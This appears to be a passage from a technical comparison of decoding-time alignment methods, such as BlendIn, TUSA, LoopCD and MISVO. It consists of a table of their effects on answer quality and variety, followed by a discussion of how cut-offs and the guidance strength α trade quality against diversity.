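| Method | Effect on quality | Variety across repeated answers | Tested with a small preference-tuned pair steering a larger model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning's filter | Slightly fewer factual errors at one setting, more at two | Not measured | Yes, at α = 1 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | Usually better than the DPO model alone | None, because it always picks the top-ranked token | No, the tuned model writes the text |
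| BlendIn | At most 2 points better than Nudging on full test sets | Not measured | No, one guide with no reference |
| TUSA | Better overall than constant guidance, sometimes less harmless | Not measured | No, a tiny model accepts or rejects tokens |
| LoopCD, token-by-token | Slightly better than a well-chosen fixed strength | Only indirect evidence from ten attempts | No, one model and its earlier prediction |
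| MISVO | Higher reward with a smaller shift | Not measured | No, a reward function guides a search |

Cut-offs have the clearest rationale for protecting quality at high α, because they remove the tokens on which the log-ratio is least reliable. They don't protect variety and can reduce it, because they leave fewer tokens to choose from under strong guidance. Methods that leave some tokens unguided, or guide them only weakly, preserve the large model's behaviour at those tokens. Whether this keeps repeated answers different depends on whether those tokens are where answers branch, and both BlendIn and LoopCD guide most strongly at the branching points.

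Of these measures, only lowering α is certain to bring the output closer to the large model's own distribution at every token, including whatever variety that model has. A cut-off based on the large model's probabilities is easy to add and worth including in the sweep. An operator should compare it with a lower α at the same win rate, because a cut-off that merely permits stronger guidance may give users better answers with little variety.
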